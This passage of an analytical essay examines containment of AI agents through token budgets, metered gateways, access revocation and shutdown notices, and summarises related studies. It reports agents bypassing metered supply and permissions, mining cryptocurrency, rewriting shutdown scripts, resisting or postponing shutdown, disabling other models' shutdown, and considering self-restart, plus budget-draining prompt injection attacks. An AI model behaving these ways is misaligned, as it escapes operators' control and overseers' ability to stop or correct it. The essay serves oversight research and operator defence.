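Token use fell by 90%. The token limit itself can't have caused this, because no agent under contract came close to it. Ye and Tan report a variance of 10.1 million, which gives a standard deviation of about 3,200 tokens. Among 70 values, none can lie more than 69/√70, or about 8.2, standard deviations from the mean, so no run under contract can have used more than about 30,000 tokens. The reduction must have come from the other differences, such as the lower limit on rounds and the budget updates, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

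The pairs solved 42 problems without a contract and 37 with one. The difference isn't statistically significant by the usual 5% standard. If contracts made no difference to success, a gap at least this large would turn up about 13% of the time (*p* = 0.13).

That doesn't show that contracts are harmless. If Ye and Tan used the same kind of test as for the tokens, their figures are consistent with the agents solving eight problems only without a contract and three only with one. The 95% confidence interval then runs from a loss of about 16 percentage points to a gain of about 2. Given the results, a loss of 25 points is very unlikely, but a loss of 10 would fit them well. Ye and Tan would have needed about 240 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of 7 points.

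An operator might accept such a loss, because the agents used about 6,500 tokens for each problem they solved with a contract, compared with about 58,000 without one. The difference leaves plenty of tokens for second attempts. But retrying helps only if failed attempts take little effort to recognise, as they do for code with good tests.

The second experiment gave 50 research topics to a team made up of a researcher, an analyst and a writer. Under contract, the team could use at most 100,000 tokens and the researcher could run at most six web searches. Ye and Tan report no violations of the rule on delegated budgets, as there should be none if the software works, because it checks the sum of those budgets before any sub-agent starts. The trial with the 56,000-token agent is a better test of the monitor, and it shows that the halt works but comes late.

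The quality of the teams' reports also varied much less under contract, but one disastrous run without a contract accounts for most of the difference. In a smaller experiment on 24 crisis messages, one agent without a contract got stuck evaluating its own drafts and never submitted anything. Ye and Tan conclude that contracts prevent catastrophic failures. This is plausible, but two failures are weak evidence for it.

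The third experiment varied the time and reasoning that agents could spend on 50 logic puzzles.

| Mode | Reasoning | Time limit | Correct | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | None | 30 s | 70% | 26% |
| Economical | Low | 60 s | 76% | 14% |
| Balanced | Medium | 90 s | 86% | 10% |

Ye and Tan read this as a trade-off between resources and quality. But if every timeout counted as a failure, only 4% of the urgent answers were wrong, the same as in the balanced mode, and most of the 16-point gap came from agents that ran out of time. An operator who gave the urgent agents 90 seconds might have closed much of that gap without paying for extra reasoning.

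### Attacks that run up the bill

In these experiments, agents wasted tokens by accident. An attacker can also cause this waste deliberately, by planting text in the documents and tool results that an agent reads. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which such attacks raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times. The agent may still finish its task, so the operator may not notice anything wrong until the bill arrives.

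The defence is a gateway that reserves the worst-case cost of every call. It also divides the job into steps in advance and gives each step a token budget only once, so an agent can't get more tokens by retrying or replanning. The gateway uses the business's own records to check whether a step is complete, because an attacker could plant the word "completed" in a tool result.

The researchers tested agents on customer-service and similar tasks with and without this system. The results below are for the strongest version of each attack, using a Qwen model.

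| Attack | Tokens without the gateway | Tokens with it | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | None |
| Planted text that stays in the transcript | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points |
| One huge tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | −3 points |
| Repeated false error messages | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points |

The gateway was most effective against the huge tool result. It also limits the size of tool results and trims the transcript between steps, and the comparison doesn't show how much each measure contributed.

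When the attack used text that stays in the transcript, the gateway saved tokens, but the agents completed fewer tasks (43% instead of 57%). A budget limits how much of the operator's money an attacker can waste, but an attacker who uses up the budget can stop the agent from finishing its job. Chen and colleagues therefore set aside a separate pool of tokens for recovering from interrupted steps. They never refill it, because otherwise an attacker could get the agent more tokens by repeatedly interrupting it. Under the three attacks, agents completed 55% to 64% of tasks with the pool and 21% to 31% without it.

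Chen and colleagues assume that the agent can't bypass the gateway and that nobody has compromised it.

### What a budget contains

A token budget limits how much an agent does, but some harmful actions use very few tokens. An agent can delete a customer database or email the whole customer list to a stranger with a few hundred tokens, a small fraction of a 100,000-token budget. Lowering the limit doesn't help much, because a budget small enough to prevent one such action would also prevent most useful work.

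*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) builds this distinction into a system for running agents. Before an agent acts, the system checks its budget and, separately, whether it has permission for that action on that resource, so having tokens left never counts as permission. Some actions also need a person's approval. Zhang adds that the system can't roll back irreversible effects outside it. For example, it can't recover a payment, even with an exact record of the tokens used to make it.

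Agent Contracts lists permissions in *S*, the set of skills. An agent with a contract for data analysis can't use a payment service, even if it could technically reach one. But *S* lists only tools, and the harm often depends on what the agent does with a tool it is allowed to use. Ye and Tan's experiments test only limits on quantity. An operator would still have to work back from the harm to the permissions, as a dive crew works back from the thruster to the length of the umbilical.

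Budgets are more useful against harms that need volume, such as sending spam or guessing passwords, if the operator counts the right thing. A limit of ten emails stops a spam campaign but not one email with 50,000 customer records attached. To stop that email, the operator would need to limit how many records leave the system. The resources in *R* can include such counts, since Ye and Tan's list has web searches and dollars as well as tokens. For a harm that takes only one act, the right limit is zero, which amounts to withholding permission for that act.

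## RSIGym: a research agent supplied through metered services

*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory for AI agents in which one service checks the budget and permissions before every call. The agent's job is to improve another language model. It may write training data, choose training settings and rewrite the wrapper that runs the model. The researchers then score the result on standard tests.

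The agent works in a container, an isolated software environment, with only ordinary processors. Training or running a large model takes graphics processors, so the agent has to use five outside services for that work.

| Service | What the agent sends | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Data and settings | A newly trained version of the model |
| Inference | A prompt for the model it is improving | The model's reply |
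| Rollout | A prompt for a stronger model | A reply to use as training data or as a grade |
| Evaluation | A model and wrapper to test | Scores and a full record of each attempt |
| Sandbox | A request for a cloud machine | An isolated machine on which to run code |

This is close to an umbilical, because the container can't produce what the services supply. But the researchers paid separately for the agent's own model calls, which are the counterpart of breathing gas, and didn't count them towards the budget. The metered services are more like a diver's welding current. An agent that has spent its whole budget can still think, read its notes and edit its files.

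### One call from request to charge

A training run passes through these steps:

1. The agent sends its data and settings to the training service, with a key that the authorization service issued for this run.
2. The training service asks the authorization service whether the key permits the request and whether any budget is left.
3. If both answers are yes, the training service starts the job with an outside provider. It uses the platform's credentials, which the agent never holds, and gives the agent a reference for the job. The agent can do other work in the meantime.
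4. While the job runs, the service shows the agent what it has cost so far.
5. When the job ends, the agent gets an identifier for the trained model, and the authorization service enters the cost in an itemised ledger.

The operator can open or close a whole service. Within an open service, the operator can fix a setting, offer a list of allowed values or leave the choice to the agent. For example, the operator can name the stronger models that the agent may call, or decide whether its sandboxes can reach the internet. To study changes to the wrapper alone, the researchers close the training and rollout services and leave everything else unchanged.

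When the money runs out, the services reject every operation that costs money and stop any training run in progress. Meng and colleagues don't say whether running evaluations stop too. The final charge for a call comes after the work is done, so a call could exceed the limit, as with Agent Contracts.

The stop does little harm here because nobody outside the experiment depends on the half-finished work. The researchers also pay separately for the final evaluation, so an agent with no money left could presumably still submit its best system so far.

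### What the $500 limit did

In the main experiment, six research agents each worked on five benchmarks, with $500 for each benchmark. The benchmarks covered software engineering, work in a computer terminal, mathematics, science questions and office tasks. If the starting system scores *s*₀ on a benchmark and the agent's final system scores *s*, the agent has closed

(*s* − *s*₀)/(1 − *s*₀)

of the gap to a perfect score. Claude Opus 5 raised the software engineering score from 17.67% to 50.33%, which closes about 40% of the gap. The last column averages this share over the five benchmarks.

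| Research agent | Spent | Share of the $2,500 | Average gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2,084 | 83.3% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $1,910 | 76.4% | 48.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1,343 | 53.7% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $1,096 | 43.8% | 43.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $862 | 34.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $162 | 6.5% | 20.8% |

Meng and colleagues write that spending does not explain the ranking. That holds among the four best agents, but across all six, the ranking by spending nearly matches the ranking by result (rank correlation 0.89). This doesn't show that higher spending produced better results, because the GPT agents ended their searches early of their own accord, and their low spending may simply reflect less work.

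The researchers also gave Opus 5 and Astra $1,000 instead of $500 on two of the benchmarks. Three of the four results improved, but Astra's two gains were only 7 more successes in 300 attempts and 5 more in 267. On the terminal benchmark, Opus 5 spent about twice as much and had 16 fewer successes in 267. None of the four runs used up its $1,000. With one run for each combination, the results show no clear trend.

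### Limits that exist and limits that bind

A limit binds if the agent would have acted differently under a higher one. A 31-metre umbilical does not bind a diver who works 10 metres from the bell and would do the job the same way on a longer line. It still keeps the diver away from the ship's thrusters if something goes wrong.

The $500 limit almost certainly didn't constrain GPT-6 Sol, which spent an average of $32 a run. Similarly, the web-search agent that Liu and colleagues tested made about 14 searches whether its limit was 30 or 100. It is harder to tell whether the limit constrained Opus 5.5, which averaged $417 a run, because individual runs could have reached $500.

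A limit can also affect an agent that never reaches it. RSIGym's agents can see their balance, so they can plan around it. On the terminal benchmark, Opus 5 spent $440 of a $500 budget in one run and $869 of a $1,000 budget in another, or 88% and 87%. It may have been pacing its spending to fit the budget, though two runs are too few to rule out coincidence.

In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the cut-off is removed. They gave agents millions of items to label, such as product listings, and a budget far too small to process every one with a model, so the agents had to build something that used less of the budget, such as a small specialised model. Of 60 runs, 39 ended voluntarily and 21 hit the token limit. Eight of those 21 had not delivered a complete set of answers, although the agents could check their balance at any time.

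The researchers repeated the 21 runs with the same stated budget but no cut-off. Some results improved a great deal. In recognising AI-written text, Opus 5's average score rose from 0.713 to 0.929, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most of the weak results stayed weak. After the change, 47 of the 60 runs fell clearly short of what the same model achieved when it read items one by one, compared with 48 before.

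The comparison probably overstates how much the cut-off reduced performance. The researchers repeated only the runs that had hit the limit, some of which had gone very badly, and a second attempt might have gone better even with the cut-off in place. They would have needed to repeat the same runs with the cut-off on to separate its effect from that of a second attempt.

Many agents also did badly with plenty of budget left. One saw the first 49 lines of its input file, concluded there were only 49 items, and stopped with about 99% of its tokens unused.

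Training may make agents more responsive to a budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) reports that agents trained with budget feedback completed more tasks within their limits. But when the limit was on calls to outside services, how much the agents used those services still depended much more on the difficulty of the task than on the limit.

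A spending limit that no run reaches is a problem for containment because it goes untested. Even many runs that ended at $300 are little evidence of what the gateway does at $500. An operator can test the limit by setting a very low budget in a trial and checking whether everything stops.

### A run without network access

In most RSIGym runs the agent could use the public internet, but in one the researchers kept its container offline. Its sandboxes could reach only the platform's services and some software download sites. The agent could call just one stronger model and was allowed to change only the training data. Early in the run it tried to set up a connection that the rules didn't allow, and the network controls blocked the attempt.

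The agent then collected about 2,600 example runs and trained nine versions of the model. After eleven and a half hours and $469, the system it submitted succeeded in 21 of 267 attempts on the terminal benchmark (7.9%), compared with 28 (10.5%) for the starting system. The difference of seven attempts could easily be chance, but the submitted system clearly did not improve on the starting one.

The lack of a network is probably not the main reason for the offline agent's low score. In a run with network access and the same training-data restriction, Opus 5 scored 23 out of 267, also below the starting system. The offline agent traced much of its trouble to the format of its training data, which had led the early versions to answer without reasoning first.

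### A supply outside the meter

In one further run, Opus 5 found a supply of model calls outside the metered budget and checked that its use was not charged. It had made 15 requests, worth about $0.06 at list prices, when a second AI agent monitoring the run reported it. The researchers stopped the run and left it out of their results.

The money involved was about 0.01% of the budget. It matters more that both of RSIGym's controls failed together. The agent was not charged for the requests, and they bypassed the permissions that limited it to one stronger model. A stricter budget or a shorter list of permitted models would not have helped, because the requests never reached the authorization service.

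The agent left its supply line soon after the run began, when it had probably spent very little, so it wasn't short of money. An operator therefore can't count on a generous budget to keep an agent on its line, whatever the agent's reasons for leaving.

The requests could not have shown up in the platform's ledger either. The monitoring agent could report them because it also read the research agent's transcript during the run. This is a good reason to monitor the agent as well as its supply line.

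A tether limits only what passes through it, so the operator has to know about every supply the agent can reach, including those that keep the agent running. Operators can easily overlook a supply that they installed for a legitimate purpose and never considered part of the experiment.

Comparing records can help the operator find a supply that bypasses the gateway. If a model provider counts 1,015 requests on the operator's account and the gateway counts 1,000, then 15 bypassed the gateway. The number of requests is a better signal than the bill, where the six cents those requests cost would be easy to miss. But this works only for supplies that the operator pays for. A free service or somebody else's account would appear in neither record, so the operator would have to look for it in the network traffic.

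An agent can also misuse a supply it was meant to have. *Let It Flow* (2025), from a team at Alibaba, reports that the team's ROME agent diverted computing power from its own training to mine cryptocurrency, without being instructed to.

### Whether closing access ends the work

Revocation means withdrawing access that an agent already has. A diver's welding arc goes out as soon as the crew cuts the current, but an agent's work may continue after the operator revokes its access, because other machines are running it.

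Access can also stay open longer than the job needs. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has to pass a new setting from one file to another. The agent needs to edit the second file only briefly, but many systems would let it edit that file for the whole task. Santos-Grueiro built a monitor called PORTICO that grants temporary access to the second file and withdraws it once the tests pass, rather than when the agent says it has finished.

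In ten runs, PORTICO blocked every later attempt to use the expired access. A version that granted the same access at the same moments but never withdrew it allowed all ten attempts. The agents finished the task in every run of both versions. The test mostly checks that the software works as designed, and it doesn't show how often an agent would try to reuse old access in practice.

In tests on real software projects, agents finished 31 of 42 tasks with PORTICO, which closes access early, and all 42 when access stayed open. Some tasks failed because access closed too soon and there was no approved way to reopen it, and others because the agent didn't ask for it again.

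Santos-Grueiro also notes that revoking access stops an already approved action only if something checks access again just before the action takes effect. Without that check, revocation stops only new decisions. Anything the agent has already read also stays in its transcript after revocation.

Suppose an agent schedules an email to 5,000 customers for 5 p.m., and the operator revokes its access at 4:30. The email service already holds the message and may not need the agent's credential to send it, so the email could still go out even if the operator sees several signs at 4:31 that the agent has stopped. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) sets out what such signs establish, and the table adapts part of its list.

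| What the operator sees | What it establishes | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A service accepts the request to cancel | The service has tried to cancel the task, or marked it as cancelled | Work already under way, or passed to another service, may finish |
| The agent's program has exited | That one program has stopped | Queued jobs, timers and sub-agents elsewhere may carry on |
| The credential no longer works | The service that issued it will reject new uses | Other credentials made from it may still work, and accepted jobs may run without it |

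In Zhu and Wang's remedy, the operator first stops issuing new access under the old permission. Then every service that could still act on that permission sets up a barrier against it and accounts for whatever it let through beforehand. In their tests with an action already scheduled, neither cancelling the task nor cutting off new access prevented the action, but adding the barrier did. If a service can't confirm its state, the result is "indeterminate", and waiting longer doesn't make it a success.

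The problem also occurs inside the programs that run agents. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the stop controls of six widely used agent frameworks. Some actions took effect after the framework had reported that the run was cancelled or had timed out. Five of the frameworks can pause an action until a person approves it. In all five, another action in the same step could go ahead during the pause, before the person had a chance to reject the step.

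How often this matters depends on how the model plans. An action slipped through in 215 of 1,200 runs with live models, including every run in which the model planned the two actions side by side. On more ordinary customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the fault did not appear. Khan's repair sends every action through a gate outside the framework. The gate blocked all the violations in the tests, but it works only if no action has another route.

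Checking at the last moment also protects against an agent that relies on an old approval. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested five models on tasks where an approval could change before the agent acted on it. With timely notice of the change, three avoided nearly all unauthorised actions, and the other two did less well. Without notice, all five mostly went ahead, even when they could have checked whether the approval had changed. Telling an agent that its access has changed therefore helps, but the service that carries out the action still has to check the approval.

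Sub-agents and copies need separate attention. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a sub-agent can keep running after the agent that started it has changed its plan, and that a saved copy of data can outlast the permission to read the original.

RSIGym holds the providers' credentials and keeps its own record of the work, so an operator who closes an agent's key also has a list of the training runs and evaluations to cancel. But the list covers only work that went through the five services. A job that an agent started through an unmetered supply would be missing from the list and would keep running after the key was closed.

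## Experiments on whether language models accept shutdown

A gateway can close an agent's line without the agent's cooperation. But operators often announce a cut, or the agent learns of it some other way, and it can then act before the line closes. Several research teams have tested what language models do in that interval.

The best-known experiment comes from Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, report more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model had to solve a few easy maths problems, using a command to request each one. Partway through, it received a notice that the next request would shut down the machine. A model that accepted the shutdown couldn't finish the task. The shutdown script was on the same machine, so the model could interfere with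 it. The researchers counted a run as resistance only if the interference worked.

Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* dates the preprint to 13 September 2025. The rates therefore apply to models from 2025, and newer models have since replaced most of them.

### Rates by model and wording

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) gives shutdown resistance rates for the three models it describes as the most capable of the thirteen: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4. With no instruction about shutdown, they resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's message included an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that this applied even if the task was unfinished lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%. With the strongest wording, that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally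 any other instruction", Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs.

Schlatter and colleagues report that models resisted shutdown in up to 97% of runs (95% interval 96–98%), despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. Ukranews' *Grok is the most stubborn AI* attributes the highest rate to Grok 4 with the instruction in the system prompt, where a developer puts standing instructions ahead of the user's messages. Without the instruction, Grok 4 resisted in 92.6% of runs. With about 1,000 runs per condition, that gap is too large to be chance, so the instruction seems to have slightly increased resistance.

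Schlatter and colleagues were surprised that models consistently obeyed the shutdown instruction less often when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. An operator would naturally put a permanent rule about shutdown in the system prompt.

Most of the thirteen models resisted far less than these three. According to Ukranews, eight resisted at least once in 1,000 runs without an instruction to allow shutdown, and six did so with one. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 usually allowed shutdown.

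### The reply from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a response to Palisade's first results in 2025, offers the simpler explanation that the models were given two conflicting instructions without being told clearly which came first.

The DeepMind team built its own version of the experiment and counted non-compliance more strictly. A run was non-compliant if the model did anything other than immediately request the next problem, even if it only tried to hand in its answers early. By this count, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply in 93% of 1,000 runs without an instruction to allow shutdown, and in 16% when the user's first message included that instruction.

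The team then wrote that shutdown took precedence over everything else, and told the model to keep requesting problems. They added the second instruction because the model sometimes did nothing, apparently as a way of accepting shutdown, and the strict count treated that as non-compliance. With both changes, Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. It still did so when the message added that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. In 500 runs with each wording, o3 and o4-mini also always complied.

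In a further test, the team went back to the original wording but sent the shutdown order after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time.

A small replication supports both teams' findings. In a one-week project that BlueDot published after a December 2025 research sprint, a participant ran Palisade's code on o4-mini 100 times per condition. The model resisted in about 15% of runs (95% interval 8–22%), compared with 23.4% in Palisade's test. A gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so the two rates are only roughly consistent. With wording like DeepMind's, the model never resisted.

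| Model | Tested by | No instruction | Told to allow shutdown | Told that shutdown has priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Schlatter and colleagues | 92.6% | 72% in user's message, 97% in system prompt | 2% |
| GPT-5 | Schlatter and colleagues | 88–95% | 0% in user's message | – |
| o3 | Schlatter and colleagues | 88–95% | 2% in user's message | – |
| o3 | Google DeepMind | – | – | 0% |
| o4-mini | Schlatter and colleagues | – | 23.4% in system prompt | – |
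| o4-mini | BlueDot | – | 15% in system prompt | 0% |
| o4-mini | Google DeepMind | – | – | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind, stricter count | 93% | 16% in user's message | 0% |

The two teams agree that clearer wording greatly reduces resistance but differ on whether it eliminates it. Part of that difference comes from the wording each team used, because Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than DeepMind's when the DeepMind team tried them in its own environment. The DeepMind team didn't test Grok 4, so its results don't show whether better wording would have removed the last 2% of resistance. Even when a test found no resistance, the true rate could be up to about 0.3% if the test had 1,000 runs, or about 3% if it had 100.

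### What each explanation predicts

If the models had a drive to survive, some resistance should remain after the priorities are clear. It should grow when the model learns that it will be wiped, and still appear after the model has finished the maths. Resistance caused by ambiguous instructions should not appear in any of these cases, and DeepMind found none in any of the three models.

But a third explanation predicts the same results. A commenter on DeepMind's post argued that the models inferred that shutdown would stop them from finishing the task, and so resisted it unless a clear order outweighed that reason. On this view, the instructions were not badly worded; shutdown gets in the way of almost any task, and a model that gets better at pursuing tasks will infer this more often. A member of the DeepMind team replied that such reasoning about one assigned task differs from a general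 goal of continuing to run, and is much easier to control because the operator can change the instructions.

The experiment can't settle this. A better test would train a goal into the model instead of stating it in the prompt, and check whether a clear order still outweighs it. One of the DeepMind researchers expected more resistance in that case. The off-switch game is a formal model of when an agent gains by letting a person decide whether to shut it down.

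In 89% of the runs where Gemini had been told to allow shutdown but did not comply, its written reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. A model that treats the notice as a puzzle may behave differently when someone really wants it to stop.

Thorstad also objects that the experiment used only one task, with nothing harmful at stake, and that the problem was largely limited to one model, Grok 4. Tests on newer models partly address the second objection.

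### Models tested in late 2026

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested seven newer models in October 2026. They inserted a stop order into recordings of agents at work and noted how the model replied. The recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. Six versions of the order gave different reasons for stopping.

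In the main runs, the models could ask for a check of the shutdown order's digital signature before deciding. They refused, postponed shutdown or kept working in 0.8% of responses on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had received confirmation of the signature.

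The researchers also ran the two benchmarks without any signature check. They report that Fable 5's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench then rose from 0% to 23%, but they calculated the two figures differently. The 23% includes every response that failed to register a stop, while the 0% excludes responses that neither stopped nor did any work. The table uses the broader count for both.

| Model | No stop registered, with signature check | No stop registered, without it | Stopped by a planted order |
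|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

On this count the check still helped six of the seven models, but DeepSeek V4 Pro did much worse with it. Some of its responses may not have used the required format.

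The last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers hid a stop order in a file or database result that the model was reading, and the model should have ignored it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the most obedient models, was also the easiest to stop this way. Unless there is a way to check who sent an order, making an agent more willing to stop may also make it easier for an attacker to halt.

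The token-budget warning, which told the agent that it had used 95% of its budget and must stop at once, is the wording most relevant to metered access. Without the signature check, models failed to stop after 20.6% of these warnings on SWE-bench and 31.1% on Terminal-Bench, more often than with any other wording. When the order was an emergency halt from a human overseer, the rates were 0.9% and 3.1%. Fable 5 failed to stop after 35 of 50 budget warnings on Terminal-Bench, but only one of 50 on SWE-bench.

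This is likely because the warning both orders the agent to stop and reveals that 5% of the supply is left. Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". With the signature check, the budget warning was still the most resisted wording on SWE-bench, at 1.5%, but not on the other two sets. Cancelling the task was the least resisted wording on all three, perhaps because a cancelled task leaves little reason to finish. That would fit DeepMind's result that models complied once the work was done.

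These tests recorded only a reply to one message, and the researchers blocked any commands, so they don't show whether a model would interfere with a shutdown mechanism it could reach. Concordia AI tested this with scripted cases in a November 2026 audit commissioned by DeepSeek. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro interfered in 40% of the relevant cases when it had no added guardrails.

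### Models that protect other models

In early April 2026, researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz reported that models also act to keep other models from being shut down. In the experiments, which Kahn (2026) describes in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, one model had to grade another's work or manage the server that held the other's files, and doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. The researchers did not instruct the first model to prevent this. It learned about the consequences and its past dealings with the other model from documents it came across.

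All seven models tested protected the other model to some degree, and did so more after friendly interactions with it. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the other model's shutdown in 99.7% of trials when the two had a friendly history. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials when another model was present, compared with 1% when none was. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly and refuse the task.

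Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports critics' objections that the study treats models as if they were people, that the models may only be imitating the protective behaviour in human writing, and that they may have recognised the setting as a simulation. Yujin Potter, one of the researchers, replied that "peer-preservation" describes an outcome and implies no motive. The objection about simulations is harder to answer because the scenarios involved a fictional company, though the team did find similar behaviour in Gemini 3.1 Pro when it ran inside software that companies use for real agents.

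A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the models with 50 runs per combination. It found effects in the same direction in most scenarios but could not confirm their size. The rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points, and the original team also got different rates when it reran that model. The replication also replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models tested this way, protection of the human and the AI did not differ significantly. This is evidence against loyalty among AI systems as the explanation, and it fits a broader reluctance to cause someone a bad outcome.

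The finding matters to an operator who uses one model to decide when to cut off another's supply. A fixed rule at the gateway, such as closing the line when the budget is used up, doesn't depend on that model's judgement. If the operator needs a model to grade an agent's work, it would be safer not to tell the grader what happens after a low score.

### When and how to announce a cut

A dive supervisor has little reason to hide the end of a dive from the diver, who also wants to get back and can't use a minute's warning to find another source of air. An AI agent can use that minute to tidy up its work, rush the job, or look for another supply.

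In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed how an internal model responded to an impending shutdown. According to IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report, the model was working as a researcher's assistant when it learned from a chat conversation that a system update would shut down its instance. It considered setting up an outside job to restart itself, then dropped the idea. Instead, it wrote handover notes, warned the researcher and asked for a missing key. Once it had the key, it moved itself to the new environment. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did not consider this behavior misaligned, but said that models preparing for a shutdown could make other incidents worse.

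That model found out without being sent a notice, so an operator who wants a cut to come as a surprise would have to keep it out of every calendar, chat and balance that the agent can read. An agent that stops without warning also can't finish or reverse its open changes. Hiding the cut doesn't guarantee that an agent won't find a way around its limits, since the agent in RSIGym that found unmetered model calls had barely used its budget when it did so.

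For an ordinary stop, the operator can change the agent's permissions before sending the notice. The gateway withdraws every tool that starts new work and leaves only those that finish or reverse open changes. It then notifies the agent and closes the connection after a fixed number of calls, whatever the agent replies. If the operator has reserved 100 calls for five unfinished changes, they should send the notice when only those 100 remain. An earlier notice gives the agent more time to act on the news, and a later one may leave a change half made. An operator who suspects the agent of working against them would skip the notice and have a script outside the agent clean up.

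The experiments also suggest how to write the notice. It should say that the task is cancelled, that stopping takes priority over any other instruction, and exactly what the agent must do to stop. It is better to leave out a usage figure, even if the agent sees its balance during normal work. The rule that such notices take priority should also appear in the task message, since some models followed it less reliably in the system prompt. The notice needs a signature or a separate channel, for much the same reason that a diving supervisor can cut everyone else off the diver's voice line.

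The best time to cut supply is probably between tasks. On SWE-bench, resistance tended to rise during the job, from 0.3% near the start to 1.2% near the end, while on Terminal-Bench it was highest around the middle. No point during a job was safest on both, but in DeepMind's test all three models complied once they had submitted their answers. An operator could therefore divide a long job into short tasks that each end in a safe state, and have the gateway hold back the next task.

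## The off-switch game: when an agent gains by staying under control

In the shutdown experiments, most models complied once the instructions were clear. That protects the operator only while the agent follows instructions, so researchers have also asked whether an agent could have a reason of its own to let a person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a simple situation in which it does. The agent is trying to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is, and it can learn something about what they want from their decision to stop it.

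### The value of deferring

The game has two players, an agent and a person. The agent is considering an action, such as deleting files that look like duplicates. The action is worth *U* to the person, where *U* may be positive or negative. The person knows *U*, and the agent has only probabilities for it. The agent moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, without giving the person a chance to stop it. The result is *U*.
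- It can switch itself off. The result is 0.
- It can defer, which means announcing the action and waiting. The person then either allows it, for a result of *U*, or switches the agent off, for a result of 0.

The agent's only aim is to get the best result for the person, so being switched off costs it nothing in itself.

An agent that decides alone compares the average value of acting, E[*U*], with 0 and picks the larger. Its expected result is max(E[*U*], 0). A person who decides correctly allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, so the result is *U* or 0, whichever is larger. Averaged over the agent's uncertainty, that comes to E[max(*U*, 0)]. The gain from deferring is therefore

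Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0).

In the left-hand term someone chooses after learning *U*, and in the right-hand term the agent chooses before learning it. The gain can't be negative, because max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* or 0. The gain is zero if the agent is already sure whether the action is good or bad, and positive if the agent thinks both are possible.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person stops the action whenever it would do harm. The agent gains 4 by deferring, so it would accept any loss smaller than 4 to keep the off switch working.

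### When the person makes mistakes

If the person gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, deferring yields

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

Deferring is better than acting as long as *e* is below 0.4, which is also the chance that the agent would be wrong if it acted alone. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the agent should defer to anyone who makes fewer mistakes than it would.

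An agent certain that the action is worth +10 gets 10 by acting and 10 − 10*e* by deferring, so deferring is worse whenever *e* is above zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that an agent with no doubt about *U* should defer only to a person who never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds the same with a different model of human error. Sometimes it is sensible not to defer. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

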